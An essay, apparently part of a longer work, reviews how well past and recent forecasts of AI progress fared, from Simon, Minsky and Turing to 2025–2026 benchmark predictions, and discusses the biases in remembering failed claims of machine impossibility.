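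Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". He was wrong. Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate this forecast, because in the same passage Simon predicts that people will keep a comparative advantage in rough physical work and in jobs that involve meeting others face to face. But people could keep a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines were better at all of them, just as a lawyer who types faster than anyone else may still hire a typist. Simon's prediction about comparative advantage is therefore consistent with his claim that machines would be able to do all human work by 1980, and doesn't weaken it.

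Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Writers more often quote a 1970 Life magazine article in which he supposedly promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Muehlhauser found good reasons to doubt this second quotation, which deserves no more weight than Kelvin's. The reporter called Alan Turing "Ronald", another researcher in the article complained of imaginary quotations, and Minsky denied having made the promise and wrote a long rebuttal.

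In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he changed the date to 1978, and in 1970 he expected a machine far beyond human intelligence in about 1994, give or take ten years. He reasoned in 1962 that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but that only about a million of those years were spent in human form. The main problem was therefore perhaps to build a machine as intelligent as a small lizard. He thought a machine as intelligent as a baby would cost many times as much but could probably be built, and that one as intelligent as the baby Newton would cost only slightly more.

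I. J. Good and the New York Times drew opposite conclusions from how long evolution took, and both were badly wrong. In its editorial, the Times assumed that what evolved slowly would also take engineers a long time, while Good assumed that what evolved quickly would be easier for them. The order in which abilities evolved has been a poor guide to the order in which machines acquire them. Animals could scramble over rocks long before any could do algebra, but computers could already do algebra in the 1960s, and engineers still find it hard to build a robot that scrambles as well as a lizard.

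Turing came closer than any of these optimists. He predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years a computer would do so well in a typed conversation that an average questioner, after five minutes, would have no more than a 70% chance of telling it from a person. No program could do this in 2000. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, about twenty-five years later than Turing predicted, questioners who talked to a person and to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73% of the time.

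Researchers as a group were more cautious than their most famous members. Muehlhauser cites a 1972 survey in which 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. Only 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and the largest group, 42%, correctly thought it would take longer than 50.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to study the whole record instead of its best-known entries. They worked from a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Expert predictions were much like amateur ones, and recent predictions were much like old ones that had already failed. They found no support for a popular theory that forecasters predict human-level AI will arrive just before they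 die.

Forecasters seem to have been comfortable predicting a wait of about twenty years, whatever the evidence, because that is near enough to be interesting and far enough away that they will not be embarrassed soon. However, the sample is narrow. In a similar collection, Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

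The pattern also can't show that the next forecast of this kind is wrong, because a repeated prediction can fail for decades and then come true. Someone who said "15 to 25 years" in 2012 was predicting 2027 to 2037, which is close to when many forecasters now expect human-level AI. Current forecasts by the heads of AI companies don't fit the pattern, because they are for two to five years ahead, which is soon enough to check.

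### Forecasts of the past few years

Todd, who writes about AI and careers, scored forecasts of AI progress for the 18 months before October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. By Todd's estimate, things they expected in six months took between six and 18 months.

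| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

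Todd's two forecasts in the table were higher than most people's. He attributes his misses partly to being unsure, in early 2025, whether a recent acceleration would last. He also misjudged how test scores grow. On a steady trend, a score that doubles from 2% to 4% in one period may double from 10% to 20% in a later one, but he had expected a rise from 10% to only about 12%.

Other reviews found forecasts to be more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated the result on a test of computer hacking by 20 percentage points. According to Asterisk, the researchers surveyed in 2016 were about right overall in their forecasts for 32 milestones. But Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, found that progress in language models in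 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts.

Forecasters did fairly well when predicting a year ahead and on long lists of mixed tasks, but badly when one type of system suddenly improved, so these results conflict less than they seem to. The questions also favour the optimists, because people design tests for abilities that AI is about to acquire. For example, none of the forecasters on Todd's list had to predict how well a robot could do plumbing.

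Most forecasters were also overconfident, whether they expected more progress or less. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no result could fall within more than half of them.

### What a record like this can show

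Few of the famous claims about what machines cannot do used the reasoning that the argument from the brain depends on, although the claims seem to be wrong in similar ways.

| Claim | Main reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kelvin on aeroplanes, 1896 | None in the letter | None |
| New York Times on aeroplanes, 1903 | Birds took many generations to evolve | Complexity |
| Newcomb on aeroplanes, 1903 | Weight grows faster than wing area | Something else |
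| Bar-Hillel on translation, 1960 | A machine would need general knowledge | Something else |
| Dreyfus on human thought, 1965 | Nobody can write down how experts see what matters | Mystery |
| Hofstadter on chess, 1979 | The best chess needs general intelligence | Something else |
| Hut on Go, 1997 | Existing programs were very weak | Something else |
| Tao on FrontierMath, 2024 | Few papers to learn from | Data efficiency |

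Three of the eight claims appealed to complexity, mystery or efficiency, and none appealed to energy use. Three cases are too few to establish how often such arguments fail. Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus and Hut were all right that the methods of their day would not work, but new methods arrived between two and six decades later. A sceptic who shows that language models lack something still has to estimate how long a replacement would take, which past sceptics did badly.

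People also remember failed denials better than correct ones, because the failures make better stories, and this distorts the record. Newcomb's claim became such a story early. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, about a long-distance flight of 1911, opens by quoting his claim from "only a few years ago". In 1968 the chess player David Levy bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, but far fewer people have heard of it than of Deep Blue. A computer did beat him in 1989, so he would have been wrong if he had not set a deadline.

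An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose experts make 100 claims that machines can't do something, and 80 turn out to be right. If later writers retell half of the wrong claims but only one in twenty of the right ones, readers will hear about ten wrong claims and four right ones. They will think such claims are wrong 71% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. Nobody seems to have collected a fair sample from which to calculate the real rates.

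Some of the claims of impossibility in Newcomb's article were correct. Congress once paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by setting off explosives in the sky, and the public ridiculed the scientists who called the idea absurd. Mathematicians had proved that nobody could square the circle with ruler and compass, after people had tried for thousands of years. Newcomb warned readers against the reply "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible". Although he was wrong about aeroplanes, he was right to reject that inference, which is no better when the wonders are AlphaGo and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

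The failures should still make people less confident in arguments of the same form. The New York Times editorial, for example, predicted a long wait for flight because evolution was slow, which is the same reasoning as predicting a long wait for AI on those grounds. But the record doesn't show how much to adjust a forecast, such as a sceptic's prediction of human-level AI in fifty years, or in which direction. The editorial's wait was too long by a factor of at least five million and Hut's by a factor of about five, while Levy's ten years were right and Herbert Simon's ten years for chess were too short by a factor of four.
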